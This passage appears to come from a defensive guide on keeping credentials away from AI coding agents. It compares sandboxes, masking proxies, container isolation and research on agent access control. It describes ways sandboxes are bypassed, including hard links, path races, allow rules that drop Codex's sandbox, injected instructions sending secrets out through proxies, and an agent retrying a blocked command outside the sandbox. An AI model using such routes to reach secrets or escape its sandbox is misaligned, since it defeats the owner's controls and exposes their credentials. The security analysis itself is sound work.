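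No file rule prevents this, because the process already has the value. Denying `~/.bashrc` doesn't help once Dana's shell has read the file and set the variable.

Dana can keep a variable from the agent by not setting it in that terminal. For a stricter approach, Dana can start the agent with an empty environment and add back only what it needs:

`env -i HOME="$HOME" PATH="$PATH" TERM="$TERM" claude`

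This is an allowlist for variables, so some tools will fail until Dana adds other variables they need, such as a language setting. If the agent starts a shell that reads a startup file, the shell can also put a credential back into the environment, so the file shouldn't contain it.

Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting works as a deny list. Claude Code removes variables with the mode `deny` before each sandboxed command runs, but leaves unlisted variables in place. The `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` setting strips credentials from all the processes that Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

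Removing a variable from a command's environment doesn't remove it from the agent program's environment. On Linux, a process can often use the `/proc` directory to read the starting environment of another process running under the same account. The sandbox normally gives commands a fresh `/proc` that hides this information. Anthropic warns that `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, a setting for running the sandbox inside a container, exposes process information. Starting the agent without the credential avoids the problem.

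### Token files in containers

Container systems often deliver credentials as files. By default, Kubernetes, which runs containers across groups of machines, mounts a token for its own API at `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. Docker Compose places secrets under `/run/secrets`. On EKS, a container may also get a token file that it can exchange over the network for AWS role credentials. Blocking the metadata address does not prevent that exchange.

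A path rule can protect these files, but a policy that blocks only the home directory will miss them. The rule should name the directory rather than the token file, because the token's visible name is a symbolic link to a file in a dated directory, and the resolved path changes each time Kubernetes replaces the token, which it does regularly. `/var/run` is usually a link to `/run`, so denying both `/run/secrets` and `/var/run/secrets` is safest.

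If the agent's container doesn't need to control Kubernetes, `automountServiceAccountToken: false` in its configuration keeps the default token out. Other tokens need separate changes.

### Letting a command use a secret it cannot read

Removing a credential also blocks its legitimate uses. Suppose Dana wants the agent to open pull requests with GitHub's command-line client, which reads its token from `GH_TOKEN`. The client can't log in unless that variable is set, but setting it lets any sandboxed script read the token.

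Masking is a way around this. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a placeholder for the session and keeps the real token outside:

1. The client reads the placeholder from `GH_TOKEN` and puts it in a request to `api.github.com`.
2. The request goes to Claude Code's proxy, which checks that the host may receive this credential.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

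A script that prints `GH_TOKEN` gets only the placeholder, which GitHub would reject if it arrived by another route.

The proxy must decrypt the request to make the replacement, so Dana must turn on `network.tlsTerminate`, an experimental setting that enables this. The destination must also be among the allowed domains. Dana can use `injectHosts` to list which of those hosts may receive the credential. For most entries without that list, every allowed host can receive the real value.

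That default is risky because a site that stores what it receives and shows it again could return the real token to the agent. Dana should list only the hosts that need the token and give it as few permissions as possible.

Masking hides the token but doesn't reduce its permissions, so a misled agent could still delete a repository through the approved host if the token allows it. Grepular's *Auth Proxy Injection for LLMs* describes a personal sandbox whose proxy can limit a credential to GET and HEAD requests, which normally only read data. That limit would suit an agent that only reads bug reports, but not Dana's pull requests.

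Other products use the same method. In Docker's agent sandboxes, a variable can hold a marker such as `proxy-managed` while a proxy supplies the stored secret, according to Docker's *Credentials*. The OAuth passthrough option turns this off and sends the real login token into the sandbox. Varlock, which makes a masking proxy, warns that its product alone isn't a hard boundary, because the agent still runs under the user's account on the same machine. Without a sandbox, a command may find the real secret where the proxy keeps it.

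### When masking fails

Most masking failures only break a login. If Dana forgets `tlsTerminate`, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and GitHub rejects it. `claude doctor` warns about this mistake.

Amazon's credentials are harder to mask because programs use the secret key to sign each request, and signing with a placeholder produces a wrong signature. The proxy can compute a new signature if Dana masks both the key's identifier and the secret, but requests fail if Dana masks only the secret. Some special kinds of request, such as streaming uploads, fail even when both are masked.

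Masking can't help with most database passwords either, because most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and can't connect from the sandbox. Putting the credentials for a throwaway database in `.env` is still the better solution.

Claude Code can mask credential files as well as environment variables. On Linux, sandboxed commands then read a copy of the file with a placeholder in place of the secret. If the file also contains other settings, as `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` does, Dana supplies a pattern that picks out the token. If the pattern matches nothing and `onExtractNoMatch` is set to its default, `warn`, Claude Code skips the entry, and commands can read the real file, including the token.

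Anthropic chose to leave the file readable by default when the pattern finds no match, because some credentials may legitimately be absent. But a pattern can also stop matching because a client update changes the file's layout. The token then becomes readable while the client keeps working. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` blocks the file instead, and Dana would notice the failed login.

Claude Code blocks anything it can't mask safely: directories, wildcard patterns, files over 8 MiB and files that aren't UTF-8 text. On macOS, it blocks every file set to be masked instead of making a masked copy, so a configuration that works on another operating system would stop a client program from using the file on a Mac.

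Claude Code ignores masking entries in a repository's settings because they authorise the proxy to send a real credential. A masking entry that a team commits to its project therefore leaves the real value in the environment. Entries with the mode `deny` work from any settings file and override masking for the same variable.

Before relying on a mask, Dana can put a dummy value in the variable or file and ask the agent to print it with a sandboxed command. The output should show a placeholder instead of the value. A masked file is worth retesting after each update to the program that writes the file.

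## Choosing where the rules are enforced

A rule against reading `~/.aws` does nothing until a program applies it. The agent program can check each request before carrying it out, or the operating system can check each time a process opens a file. Dana can also run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine that has no `~/.aws` in it. These options detect different accesses. The operating-system mechanisms also differ in how they express a denial, so the same line in a settings file may protect different files on Linux and macOS.

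### What each place sees, misses and costs

The agent program has the most information about a request. It has the requested path, the tool and Dana's settings, so it can show Dana a question or send the model the reason for a refusal. Checking rules there needs no extra software and takes almost no time. But the agent program can detect a file access only if it is part of a tool call. Once `npm test` is running, the program can't detect which files the tests open.

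The operating system handles every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it. It checks the rules as it opens the file, after following any links, so an attacker has no gap between check and use to exploit. However, it has no information about why a process is opening a file, so it can't distinguish a test that needs the database password from a malicious package that steals it. The process usually gets an ordinary error such as "Permission denied", which may not show the agent that a policy caused it.

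A confined process may also act through an unconfined one, as with Docker's socket. Anthropic's macOS sandbox blocks Apple Events, which are messages between applications, because a sandboxed command could use them to launch a program outside the sandbox. In WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, a command can start Windows programs through a socket, and the sandbox can block that socket only if the user has installed an optional filter.

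The main drawback of an operating-system sandbox is that some commands stop working. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does Watchman, a file-watching service that the test runner Jest may use. `git checkout` fails if it has to replace a file that the sandbox write-protects. Claude Code also has no sandbox on native Windows.

A container or virtual machine protects a file by leaving it out. Nothing that runs inside can read the file, including the agent program, its helper processes and any tool Dana installs there later. But the container can't apply different rules to the files Dana puts in. If it includes `~/shop`, every process inside can read `.env` unless another layer blocks access. Dana also has to build an image with the right tools, update it, and give it any credentials the work requires.

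### Coverage in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or several kinds of helper program. The table shows what happens to `~/.aws/credentials` under three measures, each used alone.

| What tries to open the file | `Read` deny rule, sandbox off | `denyRead` entry, sandbox on | Agent in a container without `~/.aws` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Read tool | Blocks it | Does not block it | File is absent |
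| `cat` in a shell command | Blocks it | Blocks it | File is absent |
| A Python script that a command starts | Does not block it | Blocks it | File is absent |
| The same script, exempted through `excludedCommands` | Does not block it | Does not block it | File is absent |
| A hook or local MCP server | Does not block it | Does not block it | File is absent |

If Dana wants to write only one entry, it should be the `Read` deny rule, with the sandbox turned on. Claude Code adds that rule to the sandbox's list, so it covers the first three rows. A `denyRead` entry alone doesn't stop the Read tool from opening the file.

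Local MCP servers run with Dana's full access, as hooks do. So do language servers, which supply code analysis, and the command that draws Claude Code's status line. Dana can use a permission rule to block an MCP tool altogether, but a `Read` rule doesn't apply to the files the server opens. If the server has its own allowlist, as Anthropic's Filesystem server does, that list is the only one that applies. Subagents, helper sessions that work on part of a task, use the same sandbox settings as the main session.

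WorkBuddy, another agent, has the same split as Claude Code. Its *Permission Rules* describes a very similar syntax, in which `Edit(.git/**)` stops the editing tools but not a Python command that opens `.git/config` and writes to it. WorkBuddy also relies on its sandbox for that case.

### Landlock grants directory trees

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself and all its future children without administrator rights. The kernel has included it since version 5.13, although some systems leave it off. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a program first lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading files or creating directories. It then adds rules, each of which grants some of these kinds of access for one directory and everything below it. The kernel refuses the listed kinds of access everywhere else.

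A Landlock rule cannot remove access to part of a directory tree that another rule grants. The system call that adds a rule accepts only one option, which silences log messages about refusals. Salaün (2024), who maintains Landlock, confirmed on a mailing list that rules in the same ruleset add up, wherever their directories are. If one rule grants access to `~/shop`, a second rule for `~/shop/.env` can only add access.

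A ruleset allows access to files in any of the directory trees it grants. A process can apply a second ruleset on top of the first, and the kernel then permits only what both allow. A process can stack up to 16 rulesets and can never remove one. Each ruleset is still an allowlist, so to leave out `.env`, one of them has to grant everything else in `~/shop` by name: `src`, `tests`, `docs`, `package.json` and so on. A new file in `src` is then readable automatically, but a new file at the top of the project stays unreadable until the agent program starts a process with an updated ruleset.

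A proposed change to Landlock would add real exceptions. In *Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, Suess (2025) notes that a single Landlock layer can't, for example, allow writes to the home directory while blocking writes to `~/.bashrc` and `~/.ssh`. Aliases make the change difficult. In a review of the third version, Wang (2025) pointed out that such a denial wouldn't stop access through a bind mount that leads deep inside the denied directory. The ninth version (Suess, 2026) also blocks some renames and hard links that could get around a denial. The kernel documentation of October 2026 doesn't include the new option, so Dana can't rely on it yet.

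Landlock handles symbolic links well. The program that creates a rule first opens the directory, so the rule applies to the directory itself rather than to its written path. If `docs/key` is a link to `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` and a confined process opens it, the kernel follows the link, finds no rule allowing access there, and refuses. Rules also work through bind mounts. They don't carry over between the layers of OverlayFS, a file system many containers use to combine several directories into one, so the rule has to name the combined directory.

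Landlock doesn't let a confined process hard-link or move a file into a directory where the process would have more rights to it, so a test script can't bring the SSH key into the workspace that way. But if a hard link to the key is already in the workspace, the process can read the key through it, because it has been granted access to that directory.

Some other limits are easy to overlook:

- A process can keep using files that it opened before the restrictions began.
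- Landlock can't yet block `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, or `chmod`, which changes its permission bits.
- Old kernels support fewer restrictions. Until the third version of Landlock's interface, for example, it couldn't stop a process from emptying a file.

Salaün advises programmers to use whatever restrictions the kernel supports, and the sample code continues without any restrictions if Landlock is missing. That makes sense for a program that adds Landlock as an extra precaution. It is a poor default for an agent sandbox that a user depends on, because the sandbox can be weaker on an old machine without any visible error.

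### Bubblewrap builds a view from mounts

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with a private set of mounts. Bubblewrap gives the command a different view of the file system, whereas Landlock refuses access to parts of it. Bubblewrap can mount most of the machine read-only, mount `~/shop` with write access, and mount an empty directory over `~/.ssh`. A command that follows `docs/key` then reaches the empty directory.

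A denial made this way covers only one path, so if the key also has a hard link in the workspace, the command can still read it there.

Bubblewrap also doesn't support wildcards. For a rule such as `**/.env`, the agent program has to search for matching files and give bubblewrap their exact paths, which is why Codex limits how deep it searches. The list is fixed when the command starts. If Dana leaves a test watcher running, which reruns the tests after every change, and then creates `api/.env`, the watcher can read the new file because nothing is mounted over it. A file that was already denied can also become readable if a program outside the sandbox replaces it, as many editors do on saving, because Linux then removes the mount that covered it. Dana should restart long-running commands after changing a secret and list important files by their exact paths.

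Write permissions also depend on the path already existing. On Linux, an `allowWrite` entry for a directory that doesn't exist yet has no effect, so Dana has to create the directory first.

Mounting over a file to block writes only works if the file exists. If a project has no `.mcp.json`, for instance, a command could create that control file. Claude Code therefore creates an empty, read-only placeholder while the command runs and deletes it afterwards. If something kills the session, the placeholder can remain, and the user may then find an unexplained empty file and be unable to create a real one with that name. `claude doctor` lists these leftover files.

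If a directory contains `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs`, Git may treat it as a repository and obey the `config` file next to them, which can name programs to run. On Linux, a sandboxed command can create these three entries if they don't exist, so Claude Code cleans up after the command by deleting new entries or, in some cases, renaming them so that Git won't use them. A project that needs a top-level folder named `objects` can therefore lose it, although current versions of Claude Code keep the contents of any folder that isn't empty.

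### Seatbelt matches paths

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. A program gives it a list of rules about paths, and the kernel compares each access with them when it happens. The rules can include patterns, so a denial for every `.env` also applies to one that Dana creates while a command is running. Claude Code needs no placeholders on a Mac.

Path rules can also fail when a path is a link. Suppose a developer keeps settings in a shared repository and makes `~/.claude` a link to `~/dotfiles/claude`. A process that opens a file through the link ends up in `~/dotfiles/claude`, and a rule that names only `~/.claude` doesn't match that location. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore also denies the real location, both for its built-in protections and for exact paths in `denyRead` and `denyWrite`.

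For entries with wildcards, Anthropic describes this extension only for `denyWrite`. Claude Code checks the part of the path before the first wildcard for links, so if `~/.claude` links to `~/dotfiles/claude`, `~/.claude/*.json` also covers the JSON files there. Mac users who want to block reads with a wildcard should use the real path in the entry.

A link can also replace a protected settings file during a session. Claude Code starts protecting the link's target with the next command, so a command that is already running may still be able to write to that target.

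### AppArmor's paths and SELinux's labels

Two older Linux systems, AppArmor on Ubuntu and SELinux on Fedora, let an administrator confine particular programs. Their rules identify files in different ways, which matters when a file has several names.

AppArmor rules apply to paths. The line `deny /home/dana/.ssh/** r,` blocks reads of everything in that directory, and a denial overrides any permission in the same profile. AppArmor can therefore grant access to `~/shop` but exclude `~/shop/.env`, which Landlock can't do. Symbolic links don't bypass a rule, because AppArmor checks the path that the kernel reaches after following them. Hard links can, because AppArmor checks the name the process used. A profile can stop a program from creating hard links, but an existing link to a denied file remains readable if it is in an allowed directory.

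When a process tries to access a file, SELinux checks the file's label rather than its path. The label is stored with the file, and the policy defines which labels a process may read. On Fedora, the files in `~/.ssh` normally have the label `ssh_home_t`. A hard link leads to the same inode and so to the same label, and a bind mount doesn't change the label either. If the policy doesn't let the agent read `ssh_home_t`, the agent can't read a key with that label through any path.

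The weakness of labels is that somebody has to assign them. A new file normally gets its label from its directory, so a new `.env` in Dana's workspace gets the same label as any other project file. An administrator can write a rule that labels new files named exactly `.env`, but that rule won't cover `.env.local`. Copying a secret into another file doesn't copy its label either, so `~/notes/deploy.txt` is labeled as an ordinary document even though it contains a key.

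Neither SELinux nor AppArmor suits a developer who wants to confine an agent for an afternoon. Both need administrator rights, and on Fedora, SELinux leaves ordinary login sessions almost unrestricted until someone writes a policy for them. On Ubuntu, AppArmor can prevent Claude Code's sandbox from starting, because the sandbox uses bubblewrap, which needs a kernel feature that AppArmor restricts.

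The next table compares the five mechanisms for a process that may read the rest of `~/shop`.

| Mechanism | How to hide `~/shop/.env` | If somebody creates the file after the process starts |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Grant everything else in `~/shop` by name | Hidden, like any other new top-level file |
| Bubblewrap | Mount something empty over it | Readable |
| Seatbelt | Add a denial for the path or a pattern | Hidden |
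| AppArmor | Add a denial for the path or a pattern | Hidden |
| SELinux | Give it a label the process may not read | Readable, unless a rule assigns the label by name |

### Containers and virtual machines

Suppose Dana runs the agent in a container and attaches only `~/shop`. The old backup, the cloud credentials and the deployment notes don't exist inside it, and `docs/key` points to a file that isn't there. Dana's read allowlist protects the same four targets, but the container also keeps hooks and MCP servers from reaching them. `.env` and the pasted token are still inside the container, and blocking the metadata service takes a network rule.

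The protection disappears if Dana attaches the whole home directory or gives the container access to Docker's socket. The agent also needs its own login inside the container to work, so a malicious script there may be able to read it.

A lighter option is to run the whole Claude Code process in the sandbox runtime, the package Anthropic uses to build the command sandbox. The operating system then applies the same limits to the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as it does to commands, and there is no image to maintain.

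A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker must also break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Dana's rented server may already be a virtual machine, but that boundary protects the provider's other customers and not Dana's keys, which are inside the same virtual machine as the agent.

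Anthropic tells users to turn on `bypassPermissions` mode only in an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. This limits damage, since Dana can discard a wrecked container. It protects secrets less well, because the agent can still use the network to send out anything Dana puts in the container.

### Sandlock

Starting a container for every command would be slow, and a fixed sandbox can't adapt while a command runs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that tries to solve both problems without administrator rights. The sandbox divides decisions between the kernel and a supervisor, a separate program that watches the sandboxed one.

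Landlock enforces the rules that Dana can state in advance, such as which directories a command may read. Another kernel feature, seccomp, filters system calls, the requests a process makes to the kernel. Seccomp can refuse a call, or pause it and pass it to the supervisor. The supervisor handles decisions that depend on what the program is doing, such as which server it is connecting to. For example, a command needs the network during `npm install`, but the supervisor can remove network access for the rest of the run when the test runner starts.

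Pausing a call creates a new version of the race between check and use. A process gives the kernel the memory address where the path is stored. If the supervisor reads the path, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel reads that memory again, and another thread may have changed the path in between. Sandlock avoids this by leaving decisions about paths to Landlock. Before Sandlock inspects the arguments of a program that is about to start, it freezes every process that could change them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.

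Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command. Docker took about 44 times as long in total. Wang and Zheng also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, and measured network messages between two sandboxed programs.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
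| Redis response time that 99% of requests beat | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
| Typical network round trip, with the supervisor checking each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The startup difference matters if an agent starts a new container for each command, but hardly matters if Dana starts one container in the morning and works in it all day. Redis is also an odd stand-in for a software build, since it opens few files once it is running. Sandlock can hold back a command's changes until somebody accepts them. In the default version of this feature, the supervisor handles each file operation, but the paper gives no timing for a build that uses it.

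The evidence on security is thin. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the granted directories, and all gave the expected result. These confirm that the rules work in simple cases, but none was an attempt to break out of the sandbox. The paper also lists denied paths among Sandlock's fixed rules but doesn't explain how Sandlock blocks a path inside a granted directory, which Landlock alone can't do.

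Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to start on older versions. For this purpose, refusing is a better choice than the one Landlock's sample code makes. Wang and Zheng's claims do not cover kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from several customers on one server.

### AgentBouncer

All the mechanisms so far apply rules written in advance. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) lets a language model decide about individual accesses while a command runs. Seccomp pauses each relevant system call, and AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision or a fixed rule that covers it. If there is none, a model receives the user's task, the agent's tool call and the requested access, and judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary the access seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe.

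This way, the same access can be allowed for one task and denied for another. An agent may add a line to `~/.bashrc` if Dana has asked it to change the command path, but not if it is updating a README.

Joos and Pradel tested 85 harmful goals, each in four forms: an instruction hidden in the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, and a poisoned project whose tests ran the attack. They combined each of the resulting 340 attacks with a real programming task. The harmless runs used 85 tasks without an attack. AgentSpec, one of the systems they compared, applies fixed rules to tool calls. AgentSentinel watches what a command does and kills the process after a harmful event.

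| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls with a refusal | Harmless tool calls that failed | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | – | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0% | 45.7% | 13.9% | 8.2% |

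AgentBouncer wrongly refused something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed, because it blocks individual accesses rather than whole commands. In the attack runs, 79% of the wrong refusals concerned `/etc/passwd`, which `ls` opens to look up user names. When `ls` can't open the file, it prints numeric user IDs instead. AgentSentinel reacted more slowly, so 24 attacks did their full damage before it killed the process.

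AgentBouncer increased the time for a typical task from 60 seconds to 108 and added $0.0036 to its cost. The delay would be far longer if the model judged everything. A task led to about 28,000 decisions, but the model made only about eight of them, and fixed rules and earlier answers settled the rest. But reusing answers is risky. In one run, the model approved a harmless read and extended the permission to all of `/sys`, which later let an attack through.

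The last row of the table isn't a fair test of a fixed allowlist, although it looks like strong evidence against one. The 60 built-in rules don't let the agent write to the project, so it could hardly do its job without the model, whereas Dana's allowlist includes the workspace. The row does show that the built-in rules alone let none of the 340 attacks through, so every successful attack depended on a decision by the model.

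Those successes matter more to Dana than the average suggests. Most of them only read a potentially sensitive file or took some other step that didn't look harmful by itself. Joos and Pradel assume the agent may read the secrets on the machine, and they try to stop it from sending them to an untrusted server, whereas Dana wants to prevent the read itself. AgentBouncer accepts fixed denials, which override its permissions, but its default profile has none, so Dana would have to add denials for `~/.ssh` and the other known locations.

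AgentBouncer also judges paths that it receives through seccomp, and Sandlock's designers saw a race condition in that approach. Joos and Pradel don't discuss the race among the limitations, and they don't appear to have tested an attack that exploits it. Until somebody tests one, a model that judges each access is promising as an addition to fixed rules for credentials, but not good enough to replace them.

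### Which requirement calls for which layer

Dana can choose a layer by asking which process must not reach the file.

| Requirement | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own file tools must not open a file | A deny rule in the agent program |
| Dana wants to decide about an access in person | A prompt from the agent program |
| Scripts and other programs that a command starts must not open the file | An operating-system sandbox |
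| Hooks, local MCP servers and the agent program itself must not open it | A sandbox, container or virtual machine around the whole agent |
| A pattern must cover files that don't exist yet | Seatbelt on macOS or AppArmor on Linux |
| A denial must hold for every hard link to a file | SELinux |
| The code may try to exploit the kernel | A virtual machine that holds no valuable secrets |
| The right answer depends on the task | A model that judges each access, with fixed denials for known secrets |

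A command sandbox and matching `Read` deny rules are a reasonable minimum for the shop, which Dana wrote and trusts. If Dana adds an MCP server that can open files, the boundary should expand to include it. A stranger's repository belongs in a virtual machine from the start, with a fresh copy of the code and none of Dana's keys.

On Linux without administrator rights, no mechanism in the table reliably hides `.env` files created later in a readable workspace. Dana can avoid the problem by keeping real secrets in a directory outside `~/shop` and having the sandbox block that whole directory. The block also covers any files added there later, whatever their names.

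## Combining the layers and testing the result

Dana can now combine an allowlist of the workspace, a deny list and a block on the metadata service. The table shows which of the seven targets the agent can still reach under five policies. The results are for a setup where each policy applies to every process that might read the target, and Dana's real `.env` is still in the workspace. The program checks resolved paths against the deny list, which covers `.env`, `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`.

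| Target | Allowlist, text prefix | Allowlist, resolved path | Deny list only | Resolved allowlist and deny list | Both lists and a metadata block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~/shop/.env` | Exposed | Exposed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `~/shop/docs/key` | Exposed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `~/shop-backup` | Exposed | Blocked | Exposed | Blocked | Blocked |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
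| `~/notes/deploy.txt` | Blocked | Blocked | Exposed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Token in `fixtures.json` | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Metadata service | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Blocked |
| Number exposed | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

`.env` lies inside the workspace, so only the policies with a deny list block it.

A text comparison accepts `docs/key` and `~/shop-backup` because both paths begin with `/home/dana/shop`. The other four policies block the key by its resolved path. If the program compared the deny list only with requested paths, the third policy would expose the key too, and its total would be five.

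The resolved allowlist compares whole path components, so it also blocks the backup. Used alone, the deny list exposes both the backup and `~/notes/deploy.txt`, because neither is on it. The notes file doesn't share the workspace's prefix, so every policy with an allowlist blocks it. `~/.aws/credentials` is outside the workspace and on the deny list, so all five policies block it.

Neither file list covers the metadata service, so only the last policy blocks it.

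The token in `fixtures.json` stays exposed because the tests need that file, so only revoking the token helps. If a test needs a working token, one that expires within an hour limits how long a leaked copy can be used.

These totals get worse if a policy covers fewer processes. If both lists apply only to the file tools, a script started by `npm test` can read all six file targets under any of the policies.

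### When two layers multiply

Suppose one layer misses 10% of the accesses it should block and another misses 20%. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 10% × 20% = 2% of these accesses get past both layers.

Now suppose both layers use the same function to resolve paths, and the function returns the wrong path for 5% of the accesses. Both layers fail on that 5%. To reach their totals of 10% and 20%, the first layer must miss another 5% of all accesses and the second another 15%. If those remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past both layers is

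0.05 + (0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%, nearly three times the 2%. In the worst case, the second layer misses everything that the first one misses, and the pair is no better than the 10% layer alone.

Dana's setup has common causes of this kind. Claude Code copies `Read` deny rules into the sandbox, so a mistyped path is wrong in both places. The setting that blocks reads outside the workspace doesn't depend on Dana's list of secrets, so it is a more independent second layer for `~/.aws` than a repeated deny rule would be.

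### Evidence that failures coincide

The classic evidence comes from efforts to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. The method works best if programmers working separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

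Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a line, a program has to recognise angles of both 0 and 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

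Knight and Leveson studied a single small problem and didn't conclude that using several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method disputed their work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if the programs had failed independently. Using different agents and programming languages didn't remove the shared mistakes. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times, so voting removed most of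 the unusual errors but left the shared ones.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is closer to Dana's problem. Yang tested layers that decide whether an agent may take a proposed action. One layer was a set of 174 text rules, and the others were LLM judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

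| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Predicted to pass both | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges from the same company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, *n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *P* is the share that passes both layers and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The rules and the judge together were equivalent to 2.06 layers, and the two judges to only 1.32. Judges from different companies had no clear advantage.

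The sample was too small to prove that the rules and the judge fail independently, and no attacker was adapting to them. Independence alone also isn't enough. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions on cloud and deployment tasks, which they weren't written for. Adding cloud rules cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

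A layer's own score doesn't show how much it adds to the other layers. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo proposed measuring what each security product adds by linking the email, network traffic and program file from each attack, then counting how many more attacks each added product detects.

Commey's tests on macOS show that a second layer can add little protection if it doesn't check the right thing. Of 74 scripted attacks, 66 succeeded against a text-based allowlist, and 56 still succeeded after Commey added a command sandbox. The sandbox limited writing and network access, but it let commands read any file and didn't confine the agent program. The full broker, which resolves each request and applies the same path rules in its sandbox, let 2 attacks succeed and held 14 for review. Removing the path rules from the broker's sandbox let seven more attacks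 succeed, even though the sandbox still confined programs to the workspace.

### When an allow rule removes the sandbox

One layer can also disable another. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found such a fault in Codex in November 2026. ParseGap gives each command to the part of an agent that approves commands, and separately runs the command in Bash inside an isolated container. It records which programs start and which files change, then reports a violation if the agent approved a command whose effects the policy forbids.

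Li tested eight coding agents and traced the violations to 17 causes. Under a read-only policy, every agent approved some commands that wrote files or started other programs. In one group of 55 cases, all the commands used ordinary inspection programs on the allowlist. With certain arguments, some of these programs can also write to a file or run a helper, which the agents' checks often missed. Approvals ranged from 9 of the 55 cases for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code.

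An operating-system sandbox should contain such mistakes. Codex's read-only sandbox did so when Li tested it alone, preventing lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But in Codex CLI 0.171.0, if every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran the command without the sandbox, even in read-only mode. The allow rules approved 39 of the 55 cases, so those commands lost the sandbox that would have stopped them. Li confirmed this in ten live trials with two models. In every trial, the command had its forbidden effect and no sandbox started.

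The failures in this case always occurred together, because the mistaken approval removed the sandbox. A developer trying to be careful could trigger the fault by allowing only programs that seem harmless.

Li told the models directly which commands to run, so the trials don't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work. The study also excluded reads outside the workspace. Codex relies on its sandbox to apply read denials to commands, so those denials would probably stop working too.

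Li reported the faults to the vendors on 22 November. The Codex fault had no patch when the paper appeared, and Li withheld some details. Users of that version can avoid it by having no allow rules for commands in read-only sessions. The lasting fix is to make sure approving a command never changes its sandbox. Li's own approval program, ShellPlan, follows this principle. It also checks a command's arguments, and it starts approved programs directly instead of passing the text to a shell that might interpret it differently. It approved none of 4,174 attack cases, though Li designed both the program and most of the tests.

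A layer added to restore blocked work can cause a similar problem. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a sandbox with no network access and observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. They added a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. This made uploads work again, but the program checked only their destination, so it also delivered secrets that an injected instruction had added to them. A filter that blocked complete lines from the secret file kept every harmless task working, but two attacks got past it by sending only the secret value.

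### Fallbacks that leave the sandbox

Claude Code can also run an allowed command outside its sandbox, but only on a second attempt, and Anthropic documents the behaviour. Suppose Dana has an allow rule for `npm test`, and the tests load `.env`:

1. The sandbox blocks `.env`, and the tests fail.
2. The model asks to run the command again outside the sandbox.
3. The allow rule also matches this request, so Claude Code runs the tests without a prompt.
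4. The tests read `.env`.

This can happen without an attacker, and Dana may notice only that the tests passed. If no allow rule matches, the permission mode determines who approves the retry.

| Permission mode | Who approves a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or `acceptEdits` | The user, in a prompt with "unsandboxed" in its title |
| Auto | The classifier |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nobody |
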